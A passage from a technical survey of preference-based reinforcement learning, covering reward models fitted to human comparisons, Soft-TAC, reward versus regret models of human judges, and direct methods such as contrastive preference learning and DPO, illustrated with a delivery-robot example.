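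Wirth reports that five comparisons were usually enough on a bicycle-balancing task. Acrobot took up to a dozen, where EPMC had needed hundreds. He attributes part of this improvement to a more flexible policy. The learner also had ten new runs for every question, so it could learn a lot about its surroundings between answers. A program supplied the answers in these tests. When Wirth made the answers noisy on a harder task, swinging a pendulum upright, the algorithm still converged but needed many more comparisons.

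### Locating credit across many comparisons

A single comparison cannot show which step the judge liked, but several comparisons together can. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do this by linear regression. They describe each run by its *visit counts*, the number of times it took each action in each state. Let x be the list of counts for the preferred run minus the list for the other run. If the probability of a preference is one half plus the difference in total reward, the regression estimate of the rewards is

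r̂ = (λI + Σ x xᵀ)⁻¹ · Σ ½x

Both sums run over all the comparisons. The second sum adds half a point to an action for each extra visit in a preferred run and subtracts half a point for each extra visit in a losing run. The matrix in front corrects for actions that often appear together. The constant λ keeps the estimates small when there is little evidence.

The delivery robot shows how this works. To keep the numbers small, count only the choices of corridor at the three junctions, and set λ to 1. The judge prefers shorter trips and answers three questions:

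1. A's corridors at all three junctions beat B's corridors at all three.
2. B's corridor at J1 followed by A's at J2 and J3 beats the opposite choices.
3. With the same corridor at J1 in both runs, A's corridor at J2 and B's at J3 beat the opposite choices.

| Comparisons used | A's corridor at J1 | A's corridor at J2 | A's corridor at J3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| First and second | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
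| All three | 0 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

B's corridors get the same values with a minus sign. The regression spreads the credit from the first answer equally. In the second comparison, A's corridor at J1 is on the losing side, which cancels its earlier credit. After the third answer, J2 and J3 have different values. The true savings are 0, 3 and 1 steps, so the regression has put the junctions in the right order, though it gives J3 too little credit.

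The learner also has to choose which runs to compare. In Novoseller and colleagues' method, it calculates how uncertain its estimates are and draws two random guesses about the rewards and about where each action leads. It works out the best policy for each guess, follows each policy once, and asks the judge to compare the two runs. When the learner is uncertain, the guesses differ widely, so it explores. As evidence accumulates, both guesses approach the truth.

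Novoseller and colleagues proved that, with S states, A actions and T steps, the total shortfall from the optimal policy eventually grows no faster than

S · √(2AT log A)

The average shortfall per step therefore shrinks towards zero. They believed this was the first such guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning. It holds with high probability, and only if rewards add up over steps and the probability of preferring one option to another rises linearly with the difference in their rewards.

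In simulations on three small tasks, including mountain car, the method clearly outperformed EPMC with the probabilistic rule and came close to a similar algorithm that used the true rewards. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method because it counted reward collected during learning, while EPMC keeps taking random actions to explore. A more flexible form of regression, which the proof doesn't cover, often gave the best results.

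### Reward models as neural networks

A list of visit counts is impractical for a video game, where the same screen hardly ever appears twice. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used neural networks for both the reward model and the policy. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains it on the rewards that the reward model predicts.
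2. The program cuts clips of one to two seconds from the policy's runs and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie, or skips the pair if it is too hard to judge.
3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit the answers, using the Bradley–Terry model with the sum of predicted rewards over each clip.

Because the processes overlap, the person compares clips of new situations as the policy reaches them. The clips usually begin in different states, which the 2012 method of Wilson and colleagues did not allow. The program trains three reward models on different random samples of the answers and averages their predictions. It generates ten times as many pairs as it needs and shows the person those for which the three models' predictions differ most. It also allows for a 10 per cent chance that an answer is random, because people sometimes make mistakes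 even when the difference between two clips is obvious.

Christiano and colleagues hid other clues about the task. They covered the score on the Atari screens and stopped ending episodes when a robot fell over, because the agent would have learned from an early ending that falling was bad.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Usually close to training on the true reward |
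| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Mixed |
| A one-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated flips, landing upright |
| A two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Learned |
| Staying level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Level for much of the episode |

People answered a typical question in three to five seconds, so the experiments took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The last three tasks had no existing reward function, and members of the team judged the clips themselves.

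On the robotics tasks, training on 1,400 answers from a program with access to the true reward produced slightly better policies than training on the true reward itself. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gave more guidance because it also assigned positive values to behaviour that usually comes before success. On Atari, 3,300 such answers were enough to match or nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Breakout, the agent scored about 20 points, or 50 with more answers, both below the score from ordinary reinforcement learning.

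Agents trained on human answers usually did as well as those trained on the program's answers, or somewhat worse. On many Atari games, they did about as well as agents trained on 40 per cent fewer answers from the program. With human answers, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, the agent trained on human answers did better than one trained on the game's own score, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car. Each result with human answers comes from a single training run, so the differences between games may partly be chance.

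Christiano and colleagues also helped the reward model's assumption to hold by telling their Atari judges to ignore how the agent had got into its situation and consider only what happened in the clip. Without such instructions, people might judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour.

Further tests removed one part of the method at a time. The most revealing test put all the questions at the start of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so rallies went on endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and there were no later answers to correct it. Comparing single frames also worked much worse than comparing clips. Choosing pairs by disagreement mattered less, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random.

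### Fewer questions by reusing experience

The reward keeps changing while the policy learns from it. Christiano and colleagues therefore used algorithms that learn only from the policy's most recent runs, which avoids outdated rewards but wastes a lot of experience. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead stores every step the agent has taken and recalculates all the stored rewards whenever the reward model changes. For example, if new answers show that the judge dislikes driving through the lobby, earlier trips through the lobby get lower rewards, and the agent can learn from those trips to avoid the lobby.

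Lee and colleagues also changed how training begins. An untrained robot moves at random, so a person can learn little from comparing two clips of it. In PEBBLE, the robot first explores without human feedback and receives a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. The first clips that a person compares then show more varied behaviour.

PEBBLE was tested on three simulated walking and running tasks, with a program answering the comparison questions. With 1,400 questions, it matched the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. The paper's version of the 2017 method did not match its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 questions. In a separate test on a four-legged robot, relabelling the stored steps improved the results considerably, and the exploration phase improved them further.

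Human trainers, again members of the team, taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip by answering 50 questions. Christiano and colleagues had used 900, though the two experiments differed in too many ways for an exact comparison. In another test, a two-legged robot trained on a standard hand-written reward earned the maximum score by hopping on one leg. When trained with 200 human answers, it learned to walk on both legs.

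### The same push for every step

The methods of 2017 and 2021 fit their reward models with the same loss. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual answer, known as the *cross-entropy loss*. If the judge prefers A and the model gave that answer a probability P, then

loss = −ln P, where P = 1 / (1 + e^−(R̂(A) − R̂(B)))

The derivative of the loss is −(1 − P) with respect to R̂(A) and +(1 − P) with respect to R̂(B). Each total is a sum of predicted rewards, so the derivative with respect to each reward is the same as for its total. To lower the loss, training raises the predicted reward of every step in A, and lowers that of every step in B, by 1 − P times a small learning rate.

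In the running example, suppose all predicted rewards start at zero. Then P is one half, so each of A's 10 steps gets a push of +0.5 and each of B's 14 steps gets −0.5. The step into A's corridor at J1, which saved no time, gets the same push as the one at J2, which saved three steps. If the learning rate is 0.1 and A and B share no steps, the total predicted rewards become +0.5 for A and −0.7 for B. P rises to 0.77, so if the same comparison comes up again, the push is only 0.23.

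If the two runs take the same action in the same state, the pushes add up:

push on r̂(s, a) = (1 − P) · (visits in A − visits in B)

If both runs visit a state-action pair equally often, the comparison does not directly change that pair's estimated reward. For example, if both routes end with the same step through the mail-room door, the comparison provides no direct evidence about that step.

When all rewards are zero, this push equals the ½x in the regression of Novoseller and colleagues. So in both methods, one comparison gives every step the same amount of credit, and steps come to differ only as they appear in different combinations of winning and losing runs. If A's corridors at J1 and J2 always occurred together, no number of comparisons could separate their rewards. Some later methods weight the steps of a segment unequally to learn more from each comparison.

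A neural network calculates rewards from shared parameters instead of storing a separate reward for every state and action, so a push on one step also changes the rewards of similar steps. Suppose the reward model has a weight for being in a crowded area, and route A spends 1 step in crowds while route B spends 6. At the start of training, the push on that weight is 0.5 × (1 − 6) = −2.5. The model will then predict a lower reward for any crowded place, including a cafeteria that the robot has never entered. The reward for the step through the mail-room door can also change, even though its own pushes cancel, because it shares parameters with other steps.

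This is how a few hundred answers can train a reward model for millions of steps, but it also spreads mistakes. If most of B's steps happen to cross a blue carpet, the model may learn to assign low reward to blue carpets, and the policy will avoid them until a later comparison corrects the model.

### One score for a whole response

Developers of language models use a simpler form of the same loss. A person compares two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model gives each complete response one score. Training pushes the preferred response's score up by 1 − P and the other's down by the same amount. There is no sum over steps, so the reward model does not have to divide credit among steps. If a twenty-sentence response loses because one sentence is false, the model has to learn from other comparisons that false sentences lower the score. The reinforcement learning algorithm then has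 to work out which words contributed to the response's score.

Earlier work on summarising texts was closer to the robot examples. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes a system in which the state is the summary so far and each action adds a sentence from the original text. The system fitted a linear score to preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula. The usual alternative was ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. Abdelkareem and colleagues report that learning from preferences instead produced results that agreed better with human judgements of quality.

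### When an answer contradicts the model

Abdelkareem and colleagues also report on a benchmark that simulated judges who make mistakes. The 2017 method and PEBBLE performed well only when the judge made no errors, and became much worse as the answers became more random. The cross-entropy loss may be partly responsible. If the model assigns a probability close to 1 to B being better and the judge picks A, then P is close to 0 and the push is close to its maximum of 1. The most surprising answers therefore have the most influence, and some of them will be mistakes.

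Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, propose a different loss. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well a reward function agrees with a set of preferences. Without ties, it is

(pairs ranked correctly − pairs ranked incorrectly) / all pairs

so a reward function that gets 111 of 148 pairs right scores 0.5. A learner cannot maximise this directly, because a small change in the reward usually changes no rankings and so provides no gradient. Muslimani and colleagues replace the count with a smooth curve. If d is the return of the preferred run minus the return of the other, each pair contributes tanh(αd), which rises gradually from −1 to +1. The setting α controls how steep the curve is. Their loss, called *Soft-TAC*, is 1 minus the average over all pairs.

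With α = ½, the loss for one pair is 2(1 − P) instead of −ln P, and the push is 2P(1 − P) instead of 1 − P. The next table compares the two. It also includes the loss that Christiano and colleagues used, with its allowance for 10 per cent random answers:

| Predicted lead of the preferred run, d | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with 10% random answers | Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
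| −1 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Soft-TAC gives almost no weight to an answer that strongly contradicts the model. This helps if the answer is wrong, but it makes a confidently wrong model hard to correct. The middle column shows that the 2017 method already had some of this protection. Muslimani and colleagues compared Soft-TAC only with plain cross-entropy, so the older adjustment might have provided part of any advantage they found. Soft-TAC also doesn't change how credit spreads within a run, so every step still gets the same push, apart from discounting.

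Muslimani and colleagues proved that wrong answers do not change which reward function is best under Soft-TAC if each answer is more likely to be right than wrong and some available reward function fits all the correct answers. The proof applies in the limit of large α, where the smooth curve becomes the original count. In that limit the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so training must use a smaller α, and the guarantee then holds only approximately.

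Muslimani and colleagues first tested the coefficient as an aid for people who write rewards by hand. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Six of them saw the coefficient after each change, and their final rewards led to successful landings 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. These six also found the work less demanding, but they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, so the researchers turned to learning the weights automatically.

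| Task | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Reference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft, landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher (robot arm), return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot), return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time | 270.7 s | 277.7 s | 276.0 s |

The reference is the reward that came with each task. Soft-TAC had the better average on all four tasks, but only the difference in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game, was statistically significant. The preferences for that test came from recorded lap times, not from people. The learner adjusted only the weight on progress along the track, and the other weights stayed fixed. Soft-TAC set it to 7.0 and cross-entropy to 0.5, because under cross-entropy the pairs that the model ranked wrongly pulled the weight down as strongly as the others pulled it up. Any positive weight would have ranked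 the recorded runs by progress in the same order, so the faster laps seem to come from a larger weight on progress relative to the fixed weights. A designer might have achieved the same result by raising that weight by hand.

Muslimani and colleagues had about 5,700 human preferences per annotator, yet under both losses their Hopper policies earned only about 40 per cent of the return of policies trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues had come much closer to true-reward performance on the robotics tasks with 700 preferences. The set-ups differed in several ways, including the learning algorithm and the source of the preferences, which Muslimani and colleagues derived from ratings. Muslimani and colleagues also fitted each reward model once, to a fixed set of preferences, before training the policy. Nobody therefore judged the new behaviour that the policy discovered, which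 matches the failure on Pong. On this evidence, collecting answers throughout training probably matters more than the choice between these two losses.

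## Reward or regret: what people compare

A reward model fitted to pairs of segments assumes that the judge prefers the segment with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge something closer to the quality of the agent's decisions. The two criteria usually rank complete trajectories from the same starting point the same way, but they can rank the short segments that most methods show to judges differently.

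### Two formulas

The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model with total rewards as the scores:

P(1 preferred to 2) = logistic(Σr₁ − Σr₂)

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The alternative uses *regret*. Let V*(s) and Q*(s, a) be the state value and the action value under an optimal policy. Q* is never higher than V*, so V* − Q* is the cost of choosing a. A segment's regret is the sum of these costs:

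regret = Σ (V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ))

Each term is the *optimal advantage*, Q* − V*, with its sign reversed. The segment with less regret is more likely to win:

P(1 preferred to 2) = logistic(regret₂ − regret₁)

The order of the two terms matters. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) prints the formula with the sign reversed, which would make judges favour the worse segment.

If actions have no random effects, most of the state values cancel and the regret becomes

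regret = V*(start) − (Σr + V*(end))

So regret includes the total reward, but also takes into account where the segment began and where it ended.

The delivery robot shows the difference between comparing reward and comparing regret. Suppose every step has a reward of −1 and route A takes the quickest corridor at each junction. A judge sees the first three steps after J2 on each route. After those steps, the robot on route A has reached J3 and has 3 steps left, while on route B it is halfway to J3 and needs at least 6 more.

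| | Clip from route A | Clip from route B |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward in the clip | −3 | −3 |
| Value of the first state, V*(start) | −6 | −6 |
| Value of the last state, V*(end) | −3 | −6 |
| Regret | 0 | 3 |

The summed-reward model predicts that the judge will choose A 50 per cent of the time, and the regret model predicts 95 per cent. For the two complete routes, the regrets are 0 and 4 and the total rewards are −10 and −14, so both models predict 98 per cent.

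Regret also assigns credit differently from reward. Route B has a regret of 3 steps at J2, where it turns into the wrong corridor, and 1 step at J3. Its regret is zero everywhere else, including at J1. The true reward is −1 for every step, so it doesn't show that the turn at J2 was a mistake.

In a more dramatic example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, because the scrape incurs a penalty and the crash into the wall has not happened yet. Most people would presumably prefer the second clip.

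Chance adds another distinction. The corridor with the door takes 10 steps nine times out of ten but 100 steps when the door is shut, while the other corridor always takes 11. The first takes 19 steps on average, so choosing it has a regret of 8 even when the door is open. A judge who follows the regret model would almost always prefer an 11-step trip through the reliable corridor to a lucky 10-step trip through the other.

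A judge might instead ask how much the agent's prospects improved:

change in expected return = Σr + V*(end) − V*(start)

This quantity is +1 for the lucky trip and 0 for the reliable one, so the model predicts that people will prefer the lucky trip 73 per cent of the time. When nothing is random, the quantity equals negative regret, so no experiment can tell the two models apart.

### The delivery study

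Knox and colleagues tested the models with a game in which a van crosses a 10 × 10 grid. A move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A coin adds $1 and a roadblock subtracts $1. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep costs $50, and either one ends the trip. The researchers designed the game so that people could easily recognise bad driving but would struggle to work out the best route from most squares.

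They recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants learned the payoffs, drove the van on practice maps, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. They removed 58 people who did poorly on a test of the rules and another 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. The remaining 50 people gave 1,812 usable answers.

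The researchers then measured how well each model predicted these answers, using the true payoffs and the cross-entropy loss:

| Model | Average loss | Equivalent probability for the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |
| Freely fitted weights | 0.55 | 58% |

The regret model predicts better than the reward model, but neither predicts individual answers well. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable because participants could also answer "same", and every model's loss on such an answer is at least 0.69. Allowing for a fixed share of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues had done, did not improve the fit.

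The model in the last row of the table can give any weight to the start value, the total reward and the end value. The summed-reward model sets these weights to 0, 1 and 0, and the regret model sets them to −1, 1 and 1. The fitted weights, scaled so that the largest is 1, were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. People therefore cared about where a clip ended almost as much as about the money earned in it. They adjusted for the starting position only about half as much as the regret model does, so they gave a van some undeserved credit for starting close to its destination.

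The more important test is whether the answers lead to good driving. The researchers learned a reward under each model, found the best policy for that reward, and counted the policy as near-optimal if its performance was at least 90 per cent of the way from random to optimal. The regret model produced near-optimal policies more often with about 18 to 90 answers, but both models always produced them with about 180 or more.

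The summed-reward model needed a second set of clips to do that well. With the first 1,437 answers alone, it produced a policy far worse than random driving, while the regret model's policy was almost perfect. The first set didn't include comparisons between trips that ended at different times, so it was impossible to tell from the answers whether an extra move was good or bad. The researchers collected the second set to fix this. When they later used the learned rewards on 100 other maps with the same payoffs, they found no statistically significant difference between the models.

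The study is good evidence that people look beyond the reward inside a clip, but weaker evidence that they compare regret, because the game had no randomness and the participants may have been judging changes in the van's prospects. The researchers also chose many pairs because the models disagreed on them. This makes the difference easier to detect, but an ordinary set of clips might contain fewer such pairs. They had also taught the participants the payoffs, so the study concerns how people turn known payoffs into preferences, rather than what they want from a robot.

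Regret is also harder to use because V* depends on the reward, so a learner must work out the best behaviour again whenever its estimate of the reward changes. Knox and colleagues avoided most of this work by preparing about 70 policies and calculating how much of each payoff item, such as coins or brick squares, each policy would collect on average from every position. Multiplying these amounts by any candidate payoffs and adding the results gives a policy's value, and the highest value among the policies approximates V*. This worked for a game with six payoff items, but a complex robot would need a reward built from suitable features and a much more varied set of policies. According to Muslimani and colleagues, most preference-based methods still assume summed reward.

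### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people don't compare total rewards, it is surprising that methods based on that assumption work so well. Knox and colleagues had already found a possible explanation in simulations with computed answers, where the summed-reward learner performed better on answers based on regret than the regret learner did on answers based on summed reward.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. The reward and regret models both assign a number to each step, add up the numbers for each trajectory, and put the difference between the two totals through the logistic function. Training finds numbers that fit people's answers, whether the designer calls them rewards or advantages. If the answers follow regret, the numbers approximate the optimal advantage, which the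 designer then uses as a reward.

In the delivery example, a perfect fit would give −3 to B's turn at J2, −1 to B's turn at J3, and 0 to every other step on the two routes. A robot that treats these numbers as rewards can get a total of 0 by avoiding both turns, so it learns the right behaviour. It also learns more easily, because the penalty comes at the mistake rather than several steps later. The discount factor makes no difference, because the best future total is 0 from every state.

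In simulations on 100 small tasks, Q-learning was faster with a learned advantage than with the true reward. This might help to explain why Christiano and colleagues got a good result with human answers on Enduro, where people credited progress towards overtaking a car and so were judging future prospects.

The fitted numbers will not be perfect. Adding 2 to the number for every step changes no comparison between clips of equal length, so this error can't be detected from those comparisons. Suppose the robot can circle a block in four steps. The optimal advantages around this loop add up to −4 because the steps are wasted. With the extra 2 per step, the loop is worth +4, and the robot can collect more and more by circling forever and never delivering anything. An error in the other direction would make every step a penalty and encourage the agent to finish as soon as possible. If its task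 is to keep a pole balanced, that would encourage it to let the pole fall.

An agent can avoid this problem by choosing the action with the highest number in each state, since adding a constant doesn't change which action that is. This also removes the need for the reinforcement learning stage. Knox and colleagues compared the two approaches in 1,080 simulated runs and found that performance differed in only 75. In 73 of these, they could predict which approach would do better from whether the loop with the highest total had a positive or negative total and whether the task was supposed to end.

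Designers who want to keep the reinforcement learning stage can include clips that continue after the task is over, with a reward of zero for each step of waiting. In 30 simulated tasks, this brought the highest number in each state closer to 0, but not to 0. Running every episode for a fixed time also hides the problem, and Knox and colleagues suggest this may be one reason the practice is common. They conclude that mistaking an advantage for a reward is less harmful than it sounds, but warn that it often gives the agent an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing.

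### Changing the judges instead of the model

Christiano and colleagues told their Atari judges to consider only what happened inside a clip. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether such interventions work in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They used the delivery game again and tried to make people's answers fit a chosen preference model without changing the payoffs.

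In the first experiment, the screen displayed each clip's total reward or regret, though nobody told participants to use it. Designers can't do this in practice, because if they could calculate these numbers, they wouldn't need people to judge the clips. In the second experiment, participants learned to calculate total reward or regret through examples and practice. In a follow-up, participants learned this in the delivery game and then made judgements in a different game, with a spaceship and new payoffs.

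The third experiment changed only the question. A control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" A second group was asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to direct them towards summed reward, and a third was asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to direct them towards regret. A follow-up added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so that regret and change in expected return were no longer equivalent. The question for change in expected return was "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

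| Intervention | Target model | Participants (target / control) | Answers closer to the target model? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the numbers | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Display the numbers | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
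| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| New question, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| New question, random tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

Training can change how people answer, at least in the game in which they were trained. Whether this helps the algorithm depends on what they are taught to compare. People trained to compare total rewards did so, but the reward inferred from their answers got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the summed-reward model itself, because even answers that follow it can lack the information needed to determine the reward.

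Training in regret failed to transfer to the spaceship game, probably for two reasons. Participants in that group reported more difficulty concentrating and following the rule, which suggests that the calculation tired them. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained participants' answers already fitted regret better than the trained participants' answers fitted summed reward. This agrees with the earlier delivery study and suggests that people approximate regret by intuition.

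The results for the reworded questions are less reliable. In the game with tunnels, the question about where to start significantly shifted answers towards regret, which was not its target. The groups were small, and the statistical tests compared individual answers. Ten people who each judge 50 pairs provide 500 answers, but one person's habits can affect 50 of them, so the tests may make the evidence look stronger than it is. The last column of the table is based on a visual comparison of learning curves rather than a statistical test.

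Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest asking for both kinds of judgement. Each gives the learner information that the other doesn't. For example, comparing outcomes shows that winning a lottery is better than losing, and comparing decisions shows that buying a ticket was a bad idea.

### Judges who don't know the best policy

The main objection to regret is that it measures behaviour against an optimal policy that the judge may not know. Knox and colleagues acknowledged this in their first paper. A person can see roughly how a van should cross a small grid, but may not know how a robot with many joints should move or what it could achieve from an awkward position.

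Assmus and colleagues propose that judges instead imagine how the agent they are watching would carry on. A segment of L steps then has the score

R + γ^(L−1) · Q̂(s_L, a_L)

in the Bradley–Terry model. R is the discounted reward of all steps before the last one. Q̂ is the judge's estimate of the value of the last action if the current policy continues afterwards. The estimate may be wrong, but only by a limited amount.

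The judge may prefer a different clip depending on whether they imagine the best policy or the current one. Suppose two clips begin in the same place and have the same total reward. One ends at J2, and the other ends in a corridor with 8 steps to go and no more turnings. An optimal robot would need 6 steps from J2, so the regret model gives the first clip an 88 per cent chance of being preferred. But if the robot's current policy still follows route B from J2, it will need 10 steps. With no discounting, a judge who imagines that policy has an 88 per cent chance of preferring the second clip.

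The second verdict is useful while the robot keeps taking the wrong corridor at J2, but it is out of date once the robot learns the right one. Regret verdicts do not go out of date in this way, because the optimal policy stays the same. Assmus and colleagues' method needs new answers throughout training, which they list as its main practical limitation.

It remains unclear which policy people imagine. Assmus and colleagues used computed answers rather than human ones in their experiments. In the delivery study, the researchers assembled most of the clips from possible moves instead of recording a driver, so participants had no consistent policy to extrapolate. That study is relevant to another feature of the new formula, though, because the formula ignores the value of the starting state. Knox and colleagues tested a model that also ignored the start and added the optimal value of the last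 state to the total reward. Rewards learned with the regret model did as well as or better than rewards learned with that model at every number of human answers they tried.

### Learning action values without a reward model

If a designer only wants a good policy, the reward may be an unnecessary intermediate step. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, keep the assumption of summed reward but learn action values directly. They use the Bellman equation in reverse:

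r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · (expected value of the next state)

If A's corridor at J2 has a value of −6 and the next square has a value of −5, the step between them must have a reward of −1 when γ = 1. The learner puts these implied rewards into the summed-reward formula and adjusts the action values until they fit the judge's answers. It also keeps improving the policy, since the value of the next state depends on what the agent will do there.

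The effect on the two routes is easiest to see without discounting. When the learner adds up the implied rewards along a route, the value subtracted after one step meets the action value added for the next. Inside a corridor the robot has only one sensible action, so the two are equal and cancel. What remains for route A is

Q(J1, A) + [Q(J2, A) − V(J2)] + [Q(J3, A) − V(J3)]

Suppose all action values start at 0 and the policy takes each corridor half the time, so V is the average of the two action values. The judge prefers route A. With a learning rate of 0.1, at each junction the first update raises the value of A's corridor by 0.05 and lowers the value of B's by the same amount. The predicted probability that A wins rises from 50 to 57 per cent.

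With a reward model, the update would have changed the estimated reward for every step on both routes. Here it affects only the three choices, but it gives them equal credit, including the one at J1 that made no difference.

The answers also don't determine the constant, just as they don't for a reward model. Inverse preference learning fixes it by penalising large implied rewards. Knox and colleagues point out that papers using techniques like this rarely discuss what they assume about the judge's goal. If a task can end early, favouring small rewards may determine whether the agent tries to finish it.

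### Learning the policy directly

Contrastive preference learning, which Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) introduced in a paper of that name, starts from regret and also does without action values. It assumes that the agent gets a small bonus for keeping its choices random, with a weight α. The best policy then has a simple relationship to the optimal advantage:

A*(s, a) = α · ln π*(a | s)

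where π*(a | s) is the probability of choosing a in state s. A good action has a high probability and an advantage near 0, while a bad one has a low probability and a large negative advantage. Replacing the advantages in the regret formula gives

P(1 preferred to 2) = logistic(α Σ ln π(a | s) in segment 1 − α Σ ln π(a | s) in segment 2)

The learner only has to fit the policy, so training is ordinary supervised learning. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the learner no longer has to model optimal values for every new estimate of the reward.

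Suppose a robot chooses each corridor half the time, with α = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1 for the scores that determine its probabilities. When the judge prefers route A, the probability of taking A's corridor rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent at all three junctions, so each junction again receives equal credit.

After enough comparisons of different combinations, if the judge's answers follow the model, the policy would take A's corridor 50 per cent of the time at J1, where it saves no steps, 95 per cent at J2, where it saves three, and 73 per cent at J3, where it saves one. The policy would still take the slower corridor at J3 about a quarter of the time because of the bonus for randomness. A smaller α would reduce this, or the robot could avoid it by always taking the more probable corridor.

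The formula depends only on the difference between the two sums, so a policy can fit an answer while making the actions in both segments less likely. An action that nobody has judged then becomes more likely. Hejna and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the rejected segment's sum a lower weight, so that an equal fall in both sums makes the fit worse.

Policy-labeled preference learning, which Cho and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses a different weakness. The regret formula assumes optimal behaviour after each action, but the clips may come from many policies, some of them bad. A good turn at J2 may look like a mistake if the policy that made it then blunders at J3. The method therefore labels each segment with the policy that produced it, here called μ, and uses the value of continuing with μ:

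V*(s) − Q^μ(s, a) = −α · ln π*(a | s) + α · (expected later divergence of μ from π*)

The divergence is the discounted sum of the relative entropy between the two policies over the states that μ visits later. A segment therefore has more regret if its policy behaves badly afterwards, even if the action itself was good.

Suppose the judge compares only the two choices at J2 and prefers A's. The policy that produced A's clip would also take A's corridor at J3, and the policy that produced B's clip would take B's. If all probabilities start at 50 per cent and there is again no discounting, the update raises the probability of A's corridor to 52.5 per cent at both J2 and J3. Contrastive preference learning would change only the probability at J2. If the same policy had produced both clips, the terms for J3 would cancel and the two methods would make the same update.

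Like Assmus and colleagues' view of the judge, policy-labeled preference learning takes account of how the observed policy would continue, but it still measures the result against optimal behaviour. It also requires knowing which policy produced each segment, which is easy for an agent that records its own training but harder for clips of human drivers.

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAWS* that all these direct methods struggle when preferences are scarce, and that a policy fitted directly to preferences cannot capture complex dependencies between actions as well as a separate model can. The work they cite on complex reasoning concerns language models, so it may not apply to robots. Their method also uses the regret model, but learns the advantage as a separate function.

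### One decision at a time

*Direct preference optimization*, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same idea to a single decision. The state is a prompt to a language model and the action is a complete response. Each response has the score

β · ln( π(response | prompt) / π_ref(response | prompt) )

where π_ref is the model before this training and β controls how far the new model may move from it. The scores again go into the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the other. With β = 0.1, the difference is 0.1 × ln 4 = 0.14, which corresponds to a preference of only 53 per cent, so training will push the two responses further apart.

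With a single decision there is no credit to divide over time, so the summed-reward and regret models make the same predictions. In a conversation, their predictions differ again. Developers of chat programs have often trained each reply as if it were the last, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. Knox and colleagues point out that this is hard to justify if the learned score is a reward, because an early reply can affect everything that follows. The same program is correct if the score is an optimal advantage, because the score then already includes those effects and the best reply is the one with the highest score.

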